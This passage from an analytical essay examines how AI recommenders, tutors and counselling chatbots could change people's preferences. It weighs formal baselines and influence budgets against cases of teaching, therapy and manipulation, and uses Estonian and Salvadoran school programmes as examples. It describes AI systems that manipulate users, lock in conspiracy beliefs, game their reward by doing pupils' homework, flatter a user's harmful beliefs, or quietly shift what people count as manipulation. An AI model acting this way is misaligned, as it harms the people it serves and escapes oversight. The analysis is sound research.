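No row of the table lets the trainer nudge Diana while keeping the conspiracy theories from Bob. A ninth objective would not help if it used the same information. Let $M_B$ be Bob's model and $M_D$ be Diana's, and let $f$ be the change of labels that turns one into the other ("show conspiracy theories" becomes "nudge", and so on). Any rule $J$ that picks acceptable policies from the states, scores and transitions alone must satisfy

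$$J(M_D)=f\big(J(M_B)\big).$$

Any baseline criterion that depends only on preferences and how they change must permit influence in both cases or in neither.

A designer who knows both stories can still get the desired result by choosing Bob's original self and Diana's changed self. Carroll and colleagues grant that this is easy for simple examples. They also prove that any objective for changing preferences can be rewritten as an ordinary fixed one, if each state's description includes everything that has happened so far. But these techniques only encode someone's decision about which influence is good. A system that talks to millions of people about politics, hobbies and health would need such a decision for every kind of influence it might have.

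Carroll and colleagues caution that Diana may have good reasons for wanting to stay on the couch, and that a trainer who overrides them is paternalistic. They call the nudge correct only for the sake of argument, and they mark it as hard to assess in their comparison of the eight objectives. But readers who share these doubts can construct other examples with the same numbers.

### The same numbers in a classroom and a clinic

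A pupil who finds poetry boring might rate a free afternoon 10 and a poetry lesson −100. Once the lessons have worked, the pupil rates a lesson 100 and an afternoon without one −100. This example fits the model exactly only if the pupil's interest fades whenever the teacher stops, as new interests sometimes do.

The man who is afraid of dogs might also rate a week at home 10 and a session with a dog −100. After some treatment he looks forward to the sessions and rates them 100, and he rates a week without one −100 because he can feel the fear coming back. If each step is scored by the person's preferences at that step, three steps of teaching the pupil or treating the man total 100, and three steps of leaving either alone total 30. Most people would approve of the teacher and the therapist more readily than of Diana's trainer, but the same model describes all three and the system that changed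 Bob.

The defender could reply that the difference is in what people come to value, because poetry and exercise are good for people and conspiracy theories are not. This would mean ranking people's values, which designers had hoped to avoid. Ranking values also wouldn't be enough, because the teacher who ridiculed every other taste produces the same numbers, and that teacher's pupil comes to love poetry too.

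### Does the model leave out what matters?

Many readers will blame the model, which doesn't include the facts that the conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy, or whether Diana hired the trainer to push her. Adding this information would make the two models differ.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they expect real descriptions to remain incomplete. Designers get the scores by reward learning, in which software infers what people value from their choices or ratings. Current methods confuse lasting preferences with moods, false beliefs and mistakes. For example, software that watches a weak chess player may infer that the player is trying to lose. To get scores that reflected the moral difference between the stories, designers would need either an accurate theory of how each person's feedback departs from what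 that person really wants, or a way to put the person into an ideal frame of mind before asking. Carroll and colleagues consider both unrealistic. They add that even the true scores might be the same in both stories, especially if nobody can compare Bob's 100 with Diana's, or one Bob's with the other's.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that measuring preferences better will solve the problem, but it is less effective against someone who wants to add other kinds of facts. A designer could add an entry for whether the system lied and subtract points whenever it did, since an objective may depend on the whole course of events. Bob's system might then fail while Diana's trainer passed. But the new entry describes what the system did to change the person, so the designer would no longer be using the baseline criterion.

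Others may object that if conspiracy theories would ruin Bob's life, the original Bob should give them much less than −100. At −200, influence would total −200 + 100 + 100 = 0 over three steps, so doing nothing would win with 30. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, since the original Bob would be choosing his score to defeat his later self. The changed Bob could respond by raising his own score from 100 to 150, which would bring the total back to −200 + 150 + 150 = 100, and both would have a reason to keep making their scores more extreme.

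A designer could also refuse to add up scores from different selves. Many philosophers and economists doubt that such sums make sense, and Carroll and colleagues take no position on whether the selves' scores are comparable. But the designer would still need some way to settle disagreements between selves.

### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose one that involves no adding across selves. They call a policy $\pi$ *unambiguously desirable* if every self likes it at least as much as inaction:

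$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

The endorsement test used a single $\theta$, whereas this one applies to all of $\Theta$, the set of selves the person could become. If several policies pass, the system should choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another.

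They argue that each of the other seven objectives can lead a system to harm someone by the standards of at least one of that person's selves. Their example is a man called Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. Without the AI system he would go on longing, so an objective that scores everything by his natural preferences rewards the system for pushing him into poetry. Once he was a poet, he would rate each further step −10. Unambiguous desirability prevents this because it gives the unhappy poet a veto.

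The veto works well for Derek and Bob, but it also blocks treatment for the fear of dogs. Suppose the man was calm when he asked for treatment, and his calm self rates the whole treatment 50 points above no treatment. His recovered self rates it 200 points above, but his frightened self, standing two metres from a dog in the fourth session, rates it 5 points below. The treatment fails because a single objection is enough, however small. The bored pupil can veto the poetry course in the same way.

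The man will probably never become most of the selves that hold a veto. $\Theta$ contains every self that some policy could produce, including policies that nobody intends to use. If an AI counsellor could persuade a patient to hate therapy, that possible patient can block the treatment even if the counsellor never does this. The more ways the counsellor can change people, the more selves must approve. Including an idealised self doesn't help. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding selves the person cannot reach makes the test stricter, so the idealised self would gain a veto but could not overrule the frightened one.

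Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues had already named this as its main drawback, and they suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a company with a new app, but a town should not close its school because some pupils would rather not attend.

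Besides being too strict, this test has false negatives, meaning that it permits some bad influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. An AI system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. The original Charlie likes this result because he wanted to drink two units. The anxious Charlie also prefers two units to one because two is closer to his new target. Neither version of Charlie objects, and the optimal policy under the rule is to frighten him. Yet by his own score at each moment, his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries and still misses his target.

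Carroll and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible and the verdict hard to assess. But a matched pair is easy to build from it. In one case a nurse truthfully tells Charlie that he is at risk of kidney stones, and in the other a company selling bottled water invents the risk. If he ends up with the same target and the same worry in both cases, both influences pass the baseline test.

An exploitative therapist could also pass. Suppose he cures a woman's phobia and also makes her so devoted to him that she gives him her savings. Every self would rather be cured and poor than remain phobic, so the treatment is unambiguously desirable. The requirement of Pareto efficiency doesn't exclude him, even though he could have cured her without taking the money, because her devoted self is glad to give it and would be less satisfied with the cure alone. Neither treatment is better for every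 self, so the rule allows both.

### A good teacher as the default

Another possible repair is to stop comparing teachers with inaction. Kanwal and Tran measure how far a policy $\pi$ moves people from where a baseline policy $\pi_0$ would have taken them:

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, and $d$ measures distance. They think the right baseline is minimal intervention in some settings, but may be a human tutor in education. The proposal develops the policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues and removes an important false positive. If an AI tutor changes its pupils as much as a good human tutor would, and in the same direction, the distance is 0.

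However, the designer has to choose the human tutor. Choosing a good one means already having decided what good teaching is. If the designer chooses an average tutor instead, an AI system that teaches better than average will count as departing from the baseline. An AI tutor that gets the same result as the human tutor by ridiculing the student also still scores 0.

People can recognise good teachers without a definition, as the designer could point out, and a panel of experienced teachers might choose very well. But the panel would choose by watching how candidates explain a poem or respond to a wrong answer, and it could judge the AI tutor the same way. It is unclear what the distance between the pupils' tastes would then add to the panel's verdict.

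A more technical weakness of the formula is that it compares averages. Suppose a human tutor would leave every pupil with a liking for poetry of 0.5, while an AI tutor makes half of them love it, at 0.9, and the other half loathe it, at 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the distance is 0, even though every pupil's taste differs from what the human tutor would have produced. A designer can fix this by comparing the whole spread of outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence.

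### A budget for influence

Designers could also tolerate some departure from the baseline and set a limit. Kanwal and Tran propose two limits, a budget $B$ for the total and a cap $\delta_{\max}$ that applies at every step:

$$\sum_t\Delta_\theta(t)\leq B,\qquad \Delta_\theta(t)\leq\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t.$$

On this view, it is natural for preferences to change, and the main concern is large or rapid shifts that a system causes, especially when people end up worse off. Small influences would be allowed, so a tutor could influence a student somewhat without exceeding the limit.

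Suppose the baseline is minimal intervention, under which a pupil's liking for poetry would stay at 0.1 throughout a forty-week school year. One teacher raises it to 0.9 in week 11, and it stays there for the remaining thirty weeks, so the gaps add up to 30 × 0.8 = 24. A second teacher achieves the same rise in week 36, for a total of 5 × 0.8 = 4. A third bores the pupil all year and leaves the liking at 0.1, for a total of 0. If the limit is 10, only the first teacher exceeds it. Lowering a generous limit will always rule out the teacher with the largest, earliest and most lasting effect first, whether that teacher used good explanations or ridicule.

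Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. A teacher who raises the pupil's liking by only 0.02 a week will exceed a cap of 0.5 in week 26. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's. Even then, speed would be a poor guide to manipulation. In the studies that Roberts and his colleagues combined, most of the personality change during therapy came in the first month, whereas a manipulator can take years.

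Limits on influence may still be a useful precaution for software whose makers cannot tell how it persuades people. Kanwal and Tran argue that safeguards should become stricter as a system's influence grows.

They also propose further conditions, which would correct some errors and introduce others. One forbids a system from increasing people's factual errors. It could distinguish Bob's system from Diana's trainer, but not one poetry teacher from the other, since ridicule need not leave a pupil with any false belief. Another limits conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as immediate wants and long-term values. This could count against the ethics lesson at Riverside, which convinced some students that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and so created a conflict for those who kept eating it. But it might not count against leaders who removed all of a convert's doubts, since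 she might have no such conflict.

Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences lead towards discrimination, addiction or violence. They write that someone must make further normative commitments about which changes count as improvements. Their formulas would make those commitments explicit and open to criticism, but Kanwal and Tran don't claim to have found a neutral standard that makes such commitments unnecessary.

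### Counsel and manipulation

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that there is a principled line between counsel, which changes people's goals in a good way, and manipulation, which changes them in a bad way. He wants a definition of the difference that is precise enough that a very capable AI system could not find a way round it. He reviews the proposals he knows of and concludes that none provides one.

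The "messed-up ontology" in his title is the everyday picture of free will. People tend to think that an action is their own if the chain of causes begins with their own will, and that someone has manipulated them if the chain runs back to that person's will. Byrnes considers this incoherent because every desire has earlier causes. The poetry example gives his view some support, because both teachers planned the pupil's love of poetry before the first lesson, so the chain runs back to the teacher in both classrooms. Byrnes adds that people often call the same conversation counsel if they approve of the influence and manipulation if they don't.

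Byrnes also discusses comparing people's values with what they would have been if the AI system had done nothing. Max Harms proposed this in 2024 as a stopgap, and suggested penalising every difference from that baseline because he knew no formal way to separate good changes from bad ones. He regretted that this rule would discourage a system from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought Harms had understated the problem, since plain facts can change what a person wants, but later acknowledged that this criticism may have gone too far.

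Byrnes finds a system that gives people information but has no goal for what they end up wanting more attractive. But he thinks such a system would explain things badly. To teach somebody a new and difficult idea, it has to detect where they are confused and keep explaining until they understand, and what people understand affects what they want. Similarly, a literature teacher who didn't mind whether pupils came to see anything in a poem would be less likely to manipulate them, but also less likely to teach them much.

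In online replies to the essay, one reader argued that there are clear cases even if there is no sharp line, and that consent turns what would otherwise be manipulation into therapy or coaching. Another answered that a significant number of people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel that the practitioner manipulated them. A third thought people could draw the line well enough by judgement if they told an AI system to report anything they might consider manipulative. Byrnes worries that if people rely on judgement, a system with its own aims could gradually change what they consider manipulative, and then pursue its aims with their approval.

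The first reader is right that some cases are clear even though the boundary is fuzzy. Byrnes needs a precise definition because he is worried about a superhuman system that would exploit any vagueness. People who judge teachers and therapists rarely need that much precision, and they can be confident that inventing a disease to sell water is worse than warning someone about a real one. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect that no simple formula will reproduce ordinary judgements about the four practices, but it doesn't show that those judgements are mistaken.

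### Who steers the change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, the philosopher Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable and that some changes in them are legitimate while others are not. Legitimacy here concerns how a change came about, much as people can ask whether a government won power fairly without asking whether its policies are good. She proposes that it depends on how far the person determines the change, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

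She illustrates this with three people who acquire a taste for jazz. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it too. Finley gets hooked after a recommender system suggests one jazz video after another. On her account, Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, although both now love jazz. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the recommender system may have made it harder to stop and reflect, but nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa.

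Under proposals of this kind, whether an influence is good or bad depends on how it works, not on how far the person's values change. Ammann's proposal handles the cases of Clare and Nina well, because Clare could pause her instruction whenever she liked, while each step Nina took made it harder for her to turn back. It also explains why a good therapist lets the man who is afraid of dogs go home if he insists.

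Ammann's account fits compulsory schooling and early childhood less easily. The fourteen-year-old didn't choose to study poetry and can't walk out of the lesson, and a three-year-old can't redirect an upbringing. Ammann says her account is provisional and that she still wants to test it against parenting and education. Because she allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, she could ask how much say a pupil had within the lesson, for instance whether the pupil could call a poem dull without being punished. She would still have to explain why parents may teach a toddler not to bite even though the toddler has almost no say.

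The ability to stop an influence is also not always a good sign. A smoker may give her cigarettes to a friend and make him promise not to return them, however much she begs. She gives up some control over the next few weeks to gain more control over her life. An assessor who looked only at whether she could reverse the change during a craving would blame the friend for keeping his promise.

Ammann also warns that AI systems can do wrong by preventing legitimate change. She argues that a society that systematically kept people from pursuing new values would violate their freedom, and software could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If George asks an AI assistant to find him a hobby and it searches only for activities that match his recorded tastes, he may never discover one that would have given him new tastes. She adds that expressing values as explicit measures tends to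 draw attention away from whatever the measures omit, as when a school that concentrates on grades neglects curiosity.

A system can also actively block change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when designers record his preferences. A system that scores everything by those preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he loses interest, try to revive it. The natural-shift baseline catches this, since in the model Bob would have recovered if the system had left him alone. But it doesn't catch an AI tutor that could have interested a bored pupil in poetry and never tried. That tutor also uses none of its influence budget, and it always passes the test of unambiguous desirability because the test only requires a system to do no worse than inaction.

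## What do these cases imply for AI tutors?

An AI tutor trained on a baseline teaches in whatever way scores best, so every error in the baseline affects how pupils learn.

### Training a chemistry tutor

Suppose a company rewards a chemistry tutor for the marks a pupil gets in the end-of-year exam and subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ times the distance $D$ from the natural-shift baseline. The tutor could use the first few lessons to explain how fireworks get their colours. This costs $c$ marks because the pupil misses some exam practice, but it also raises the pupil's taste for chemistry from 0.1 to 0.9. The pupil then chooses to read or practise chemistry $N$ more times during the year and gains $g$ marks each time. Each of those choices adds 0.8 to $D$, so the fireworks raise the tutor's total reward only if

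$$Ng-c>0.8\lambda N.$$

If $\lambda$ is at least $g/0.8$, no $N$ is large enough. If each extra session is worth 0.4 marks, for example, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 trains the tutor to leave out the fireworks, even for a pupil who would have become a chemist. A smaller $\lambda$ protects only interests that raise exam marks. If the fireworks make a pupil curious about Chinese history, $g$ is 0 and the tutor gains by changing the subject.

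The initial-state baseline would lead to what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", the same problem as with Bob the conspiracy theorist. If a tutor is rewarded according to the tastes a pupil had in September, and the pupil gives up football for chess in November, the tutor can raise its reward by putting football into every maths problem until the old interest returns.

To use a counterfactual baseline, the company has to specify what the pupil would otherwise have used, which for many teenagers is now an ordinary chatbot. In January 2026 Estonia began giving upper secondary pupils an AI tutor called ITI, which often answers a question with another question so that pupils work out the solution themselves. Pupils said they preferred standard ChatGPT because it gave them answers faster, according to ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform*. If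 ITI teaches pupils to persist with a problem, it departs from the ChatGPT baseline, and penalizing that departure would train it to give pupils the answers.

Training on pupils' approval would have the same result. Ivo Visak, who runs the foundation behind the programme, reports in *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru* that pupils gave ITI an average of 3.07 out of 5 and most often complained that it asked too many questions. According to Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta*, Jaan Aru, who leads the study of the programme's effects, thinks step-by-step guidance supports learning better but pupils may not prefer it. A company could instead ask pupils in September whether they want a tutor that holds back answers. Many might agree, like the man who asks for help with his fear of dogs, but the pupils who most need practice in thinking may refuse.

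### Putting the pupil's mind off limits

Farquhar and colleagues' method would treat some of the pupil's mind as delicate state, meaning that the tutor would get no reward from influencing it. Suppose the tutor can spend a lesson in one of four ways, and the company rewards it for the pupil's combined homework and exam marks. The numbers below are invented.

| What the tutor does | Marks from what the pupil learns in the lesson | Marks from changes in the pupil's later reading | Marks from the worksheet itself |
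|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a formula | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets a puzzle that makes the pupil curious | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Drills exam questions until the pupil hates the subject | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| Fills in the homework | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If nothing is delicate, every column counts and the puzzle scores highest, with 8. If the pupil's values are delicate, including curiosity, the middle column no longer counts and the drill scores highest, with 3. If the pupil's beliefs are delicate too, only the last column counts, and the highest-scoring lesson is doing the pupil's homework for them.

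The drill changes the pupil's values only as a side effect. The tutor neither gains nor loses anything from the pupil's dislike of chemistry.

A defender could recommend a division of labour in which the tutor explains formulas and human teachers encourage curiosity. Farquhar and colleagues mention that designers may deliberately keep a system's role narrow, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. This seems sensible if pupils use the tutor for an hour a week, although teachers would have to revive the interest of any pupils put off by the drilling.

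But governments want more than this from AI in schools. Estonia's chatbot is meant to encourage self-management, persistence and critical thinking, according to Euronews (2026). The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) describes a programme in Lima that has brought an AI maths tutor and an AI career coach to about 4,500 pupils in 85 schools. A career coach is useful only if it affects someone's ambitions.

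The method also works only if the delicate state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be stable, because most people can think critically when they are influenced from many directions. A seven-year-old is worse at critical thinking than an adult, and a child who spends every school day with one tutor meets fewer competing influences.

### A lesson about 1944

A designer who puts only values off limits to an AI tutor has to sort everything a pupil might learn into knowledge or values, which is often impossible in history lessons.

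An AI tutor might teach a lesson about September 1944, when the Soviet army drove the Germans out of Tallinn. Estonian historians treat this as the start of a second Soviet occupation, whereas Soviet textbooks called it a liberation, as some Russian-speaking families in Estonia still do. The date is clearly knowledge, but "occupation" is harder to classify. It is a term in international law, and there are good grounds for applying it here, but a pupil may also hear it as a judgement on a great-grandfather who died in the Red Army. If the designer classifies the word as knowledge, the tutor is rewarded for getting the pupil to accept it. If the designer classifies it as a value, the tutor gets no reward for explaining why historians use it, even though it will come up in the exam.

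Undisputed facts can change loyalties too. In March 1949 the Soviet authorities deported more than 20,000 people from Estonia, and a pupil who learns this may stop laying flowers at the Soviet war memorial. Farquhar and colleagues propose a calculation that removes both the system's direct effect on the delicate state (here, the pupil's loyalties) and the effect of the ordinary state (what the pupil knows) on it. The tutor would therefore learn to teach history as if facts never changed anyone's loyalties. It would have no incentive to use the deportations to change the pupil's loyalties, but also none to choose its facts fairly. One tutor might add that the Germans and their local helpers murdered nearly all the Jews who had stayed in Estonia, while another might leave this out. If the exam covers only the deportations, both tutors earn the same reward, though their pupils may form different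 views of the people who fought on each side.

The designer could have the tutor present several views wherever people disagree. Good history teachers do this only for disagreements they think deserve it, since some people also deny that the murders happened.

### What trials have measured

Trials of AI tutors have mostly measured what pupils know afterwards. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a randomised trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Some pupils chatted with human tutors, and others with LearnLM, a language model Google had adapted for teaching. Expert tutors checked each message LearnLM drafted and revised it until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They approved 76.4% of the drafts after changing at most one or two characters. The pupils who worked with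 LearnLM did at least as well as the others on every measure of learning. They solved 66.2% of new problems from later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone, though part of that gap could be chance in such a small trial.

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a stronger alternative, a well-run class at Harvard. The 194 physics students studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in class. They typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and reported feeling more engaged and motivated. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) found that six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge about AI. The control group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may come from the added hours and the teachers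 who supervised them.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how pupils perform after losing access to an AI tutor. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without it, those pupils did 17% worse than pupils who had practised with neither. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam results. This is some evidence that pupils can become dependent on a chatbot, although the experiment covered only a few sessions.

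More trials are following. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of Medly, an AI tutor for science GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about sixteen. The evaluators compared Medly with pupils' usual independent revision to find out whether it raised attainment, whether the effect differed for disadvantaged pupils, and how engagement related to results.

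The tests in these trials would not have detected whether pupils picked up a tutor's opinions along with its explanations. Researchers do not appear to have published a controlled study of how pupils' moral or political opinions change after months with an AI tutor. The closest experiments are with adults. For example, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and their answers in a later survey leaned that way too.

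*Students expect clear rules for using AI* (Jezierski) reports on school workshops in Estonia where 950 upper secondary pupils discussed AI. About a third said they turn to AI first when they have a problem. The workshops did not compare pupils before and after they began using AI, so they cannot show whether it changed their habits. A better study could use the games and the two-year follow-up from the German mentoring trial.

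### Estonia's national programme

Estonia's programme, AI Leap, is the best documented. Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes how the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted ChatGPT Edu for Estonian schools. The state pays half the cost and private donors pay the rest. About 12,500 pupils opened an account in the first year, and between 4,000 and 5,700 used it each month that spring. The next school year, the programme expanded to all upper secondary grades and to vocational schools.

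Several institutions influence the values pupils encounter in ITI. The government adopts the national curriculum, which lists values such as honesty, patriotism and tolerance. OpenAI trains the underlying model, and the programme's staff refine its instructions for interacting with pupils. The agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027, and the foundation has invited bids worth up to €2 million for a replacement. Bidders must offer a system that suits the Estonian language and culture, but a new model may still answer a question about patriotism or abortion differently from the old one, even if the curriculum stays the same.

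Before pupils could use the system, parliament had to give schools a legal basis for processing their data. Its culture committee explained the change in a memorandum on the bill, the Riigikogu's *Seletuskiri põhikooli- ja gümnaasiumiseaduse ning kutseõppeasutuse seaduse muutmise seadus* (2025). Schools may process the data as part of their public task of providing education, so they do not need each family's consent. They may not let the supplier use pupils' entries to train its models. Pupils must be able to delete whatever they typed for private purposes. Staff may not read private entries, or any entries at all if the software cannot separate private ones from schoolwork.

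The memorandum does not mention a right for parents to read the chats or refuse the tutor. Under European data-protection law, a pupil, or a parent acting for a younger one, can object to processing based on a public task, and the school must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The data protection inspectorate, AKI (2026), wants schools to help pupils, staff and, where necessary, parents understand which applications a school uses, what data they process and why. This is more useful to a parent worried about privacy than to one who wants to know how ITI discusses religion. The committee also judged that the overall effect on pupils would be small, but it was assessing the effect on their privacy rather than on the values they might develop.

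Staff have reasons not to read the chats. Visak told Thian that pupils use AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal matters. Pupils who expected a teacher to read everything would probably take their personal questions to another chatbot.

El Salvador is moving faster and has published less about these choices. xAI (2025) announced in December that over two years it would bring its chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools. It promised "curriculum-aligned" tutoring but did not explain who would decide how Grok handles moral and political questions, or what parents could see or refuse. The government has its own aims for pupils' values. Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor gratuito con IA* (2026) lists new rules on discipline and courtesy, a ban on gender-inclusive language and the return of civic ceremonies on Mondays.

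President Nayib Bukele announced in September 2026 that pupils in 171 pilot schools with AI tutors had matched the German and Swedish averages in an international test. The World Bank cautioned that the result does not describe the whole country, according to Infobae's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026). The result also does not isolate the tutors' effect. Teacher attendance rose from 76% to 97% during the pilot, according to the news site El Salvador in English (2026), and Bukele acknowledged that the data could not show which part of the programme had worked. The World Bank (2026) is lending the country $501 million for its wider school reforms and has tied the payments to progress in learning, effective use of technology and stronger institutions. The government therefore has a financial reason to measure pupils' reading and maths but not their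 values.

### Rules for minors

Developers' general rules mostly concern age and safety. OpenAI's consumer terms set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission below 18. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, but lets other organisations build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for teenage users to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put safety ahead of other goals and encourage teenagers to seek support from people they know. The Model Spec also forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. That rule would not cover an agenda that a school or ministry had written into the tutor's instructions.

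The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, subject to the same condition of significant harm as its ban on subliminal techniques. The Act also classifies systems that assess learning outcomes as high-risk, including when schools use the results to steer a pupil's learning. Many adaptive tutors would fall into this category. Their suppliers will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, but those duties do not apply yet. Estonian schools are already barred from letting an AI system decide pupils' grades on its own unless a specific law allows it.

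In English law, the Education Act 1996 comes closer to the problem of values. It forbids schools to promote partisan political views in teaching and requires them to take reasonable steps to present opposing views to pupils in a balanced way. Parliament wrote this rule for human teachers, but a school that uses an AI tutor for a politics lesson still has to comply. The rule concerns how the school teaches, so a lesson can comply even if pupils change their minds.

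Andra Siibak, a media researcher at the University of Tartu, points out in *Tehisintellekt hariduses* (2026) that public debate about these technologies draws much more on adults' opinions than on children's. Asking children would improve the rules, although the youngest can hardly judge a tutor they have used since they learned to read.

### Growing up with a tutor

Estonia's pupils get ITI at about sixteen, when they already have tastes and loyalties that it did not help to form, but El Salvador's reforms start in second grade. A girl who has an AI tutor from seven to sixteen will have no adolescent values that formed without it. An assessor therefore could not use her preferences at twelve or her gratitude at eighteen as a reference independent of the tutor, and the same problem arises with parents.

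The natural-shift baseline needs children who grow up without the tutor, and they are becoming harder to find. According to Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación*, El Salvador's programme began in ten schools in 2024 and now covers about a thousand. Bukele wants it in every public school within eighteen months. After that, an assessor might have to compare pupils who use a new version of the tutor with pupils who used the last one. If the test allows a shift of 0.1 between versions, the total shift can reach $0.1k$ after $k$ versions. In eight versions, a taste could rise from 0.1 to 0.9 with every comparison passing the test.

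A defender could point out that children can do without an AI tutor, though not without a carer in infancy, so a government could introduce the software in some districts several years before the rest. This would be well worth doing, since comparing the districts would show what the tutor changes. The comparison would be imperfect, because children without the tutor would still have friends, siblings and teachers who used one. It also would not show whether the changes came from good teaching.

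### What schools could require

Schools could start by declaring what they want a tutor to change in pupils. A pupil who knows that ITI asks questions to build persistence can argue with that aim or ask for an exception before an exam. A declaration also lets outsiders judge the aim and notice when the tutor is promoting something else. It doesn't make the aim good, since propagandists declare their aims too, as China's education ministry did.

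They could also require developers to publish the tutor's instructions and teaching materials, with a record of every change. Cantoni and colleagues could count how often "election" appeared in Chinese textbooks because every pupil had the same book. An AI tutor writes a new lesson for each pupil, so published instructions reveal only part of what pupils hear. Auditors could fill some of the gap by posing as pupils with different family histories, asking about 1944 in both Estonian and Russian, and publishing the replies. The Estonian Language Institute already compares models on language, culture and safety, and the programme plans to extend this work to school subjects, according to a presentation by Visak (2026). But an audit that lasts an afternoon may miss an influence that builds up over years.

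A more direct check on indoctrination is to test whether pupils can argue against what they have learned. After a unit on eating meat, pupils could write the best case for the view they reject and explain what evidence would change their minds, without the tutor's help. One objection is that pupils can memorise counterarguments without taking them seriously, and some sects train their members to recite and refute critics. Examiners could make this harder by using arguments the pupils have not met. Another objection is that no one should have to argue that the deportations of 1949 never happened. For well-established facts, the examiner could ask how historians know them and what kind of discovery would make historians revise the account.

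Finally, a named adult should answer for what the tutor teaches. The LearnLM trial showed that experts can check every message before a pupil sees it, but checking every message gives up much of the saving that makes AI tutors attractive. Supervisors who find little to correct may also stop reading carefully. A teacher or parent can sit near a seven-year-old and read the screen. A sixteen-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy, so the adult might investigate complaints but read only the exchanges that the pupil chooses to share. But a pupil whom the tutor has successfully manipulated may see nothing to complain about, so the adult also needs to see the auditors' findings.

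## What do these cases imply for AI counselling?

Many people who confide in a chatbot are unhappy with their own thoughts, and some are wrong about which thoughts are harming them. A developer who trains the chatbot on users' preferences therefore has to decide which preferences to trust.

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Charlie, a user who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, to show what can go wrong. The developer first builds a model of what Charlie approves of now. The chatbot then practises on simulated conversations and learns to give the replies that the model predicts he would approve of most. Suppose Charlie believes that his friends invite him out only from pity, and that it is kind to refuse. Replies that agree with him score higher than replies that ask for evidence, so the chatbot learns to agree. If Charlie starts to doubt the belief in spring, the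 chatbot will still argue for it, because its training was based on what he approved of the previous autumn.

### Waiting for Charlie to recover

A developer could instead use Charlie's natural course, meaning how his thinking would develop without the chatbot, as the baseline. A rule that forbids any change to that course would prevent the chatbot from treating him. A milder rule would let the chatbot act, but score each week's replies by what Charlie would have thought that week without it.

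Suppose he has a 2% chance each week of starting to doubt his belief unaided, and that once he doubts it he never goes back. The chance that he would have come to doubt it by week $t$ is $p_t=1-0.98^t$. If agreeing with the belief scores 1 with a Charlie who holds it and −1 with a Charlie who doubts it, the expected score for agreeing is

$$(1-p_t)-p_t=1-2p_t.$$

This stays positive until $p_t$ passes one half, in week 35. The chatbot would therefore agree with Charlie for 34 weeks before it gained anything by helping him. It would do so even if he recovered in week 3, because the score is based on how Charlie would be if he had never had a chatbot.

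Scoring the chatbot by Charlie's final preferences removes the delay. A recovered Charlie would probably be grateful, so the chatbot can score well by helping him. But it can score just as well by convincing him that he was right about his friends and that nobody else understands him. This may be easier, since Charlie already half believes it.

### Sycophancy

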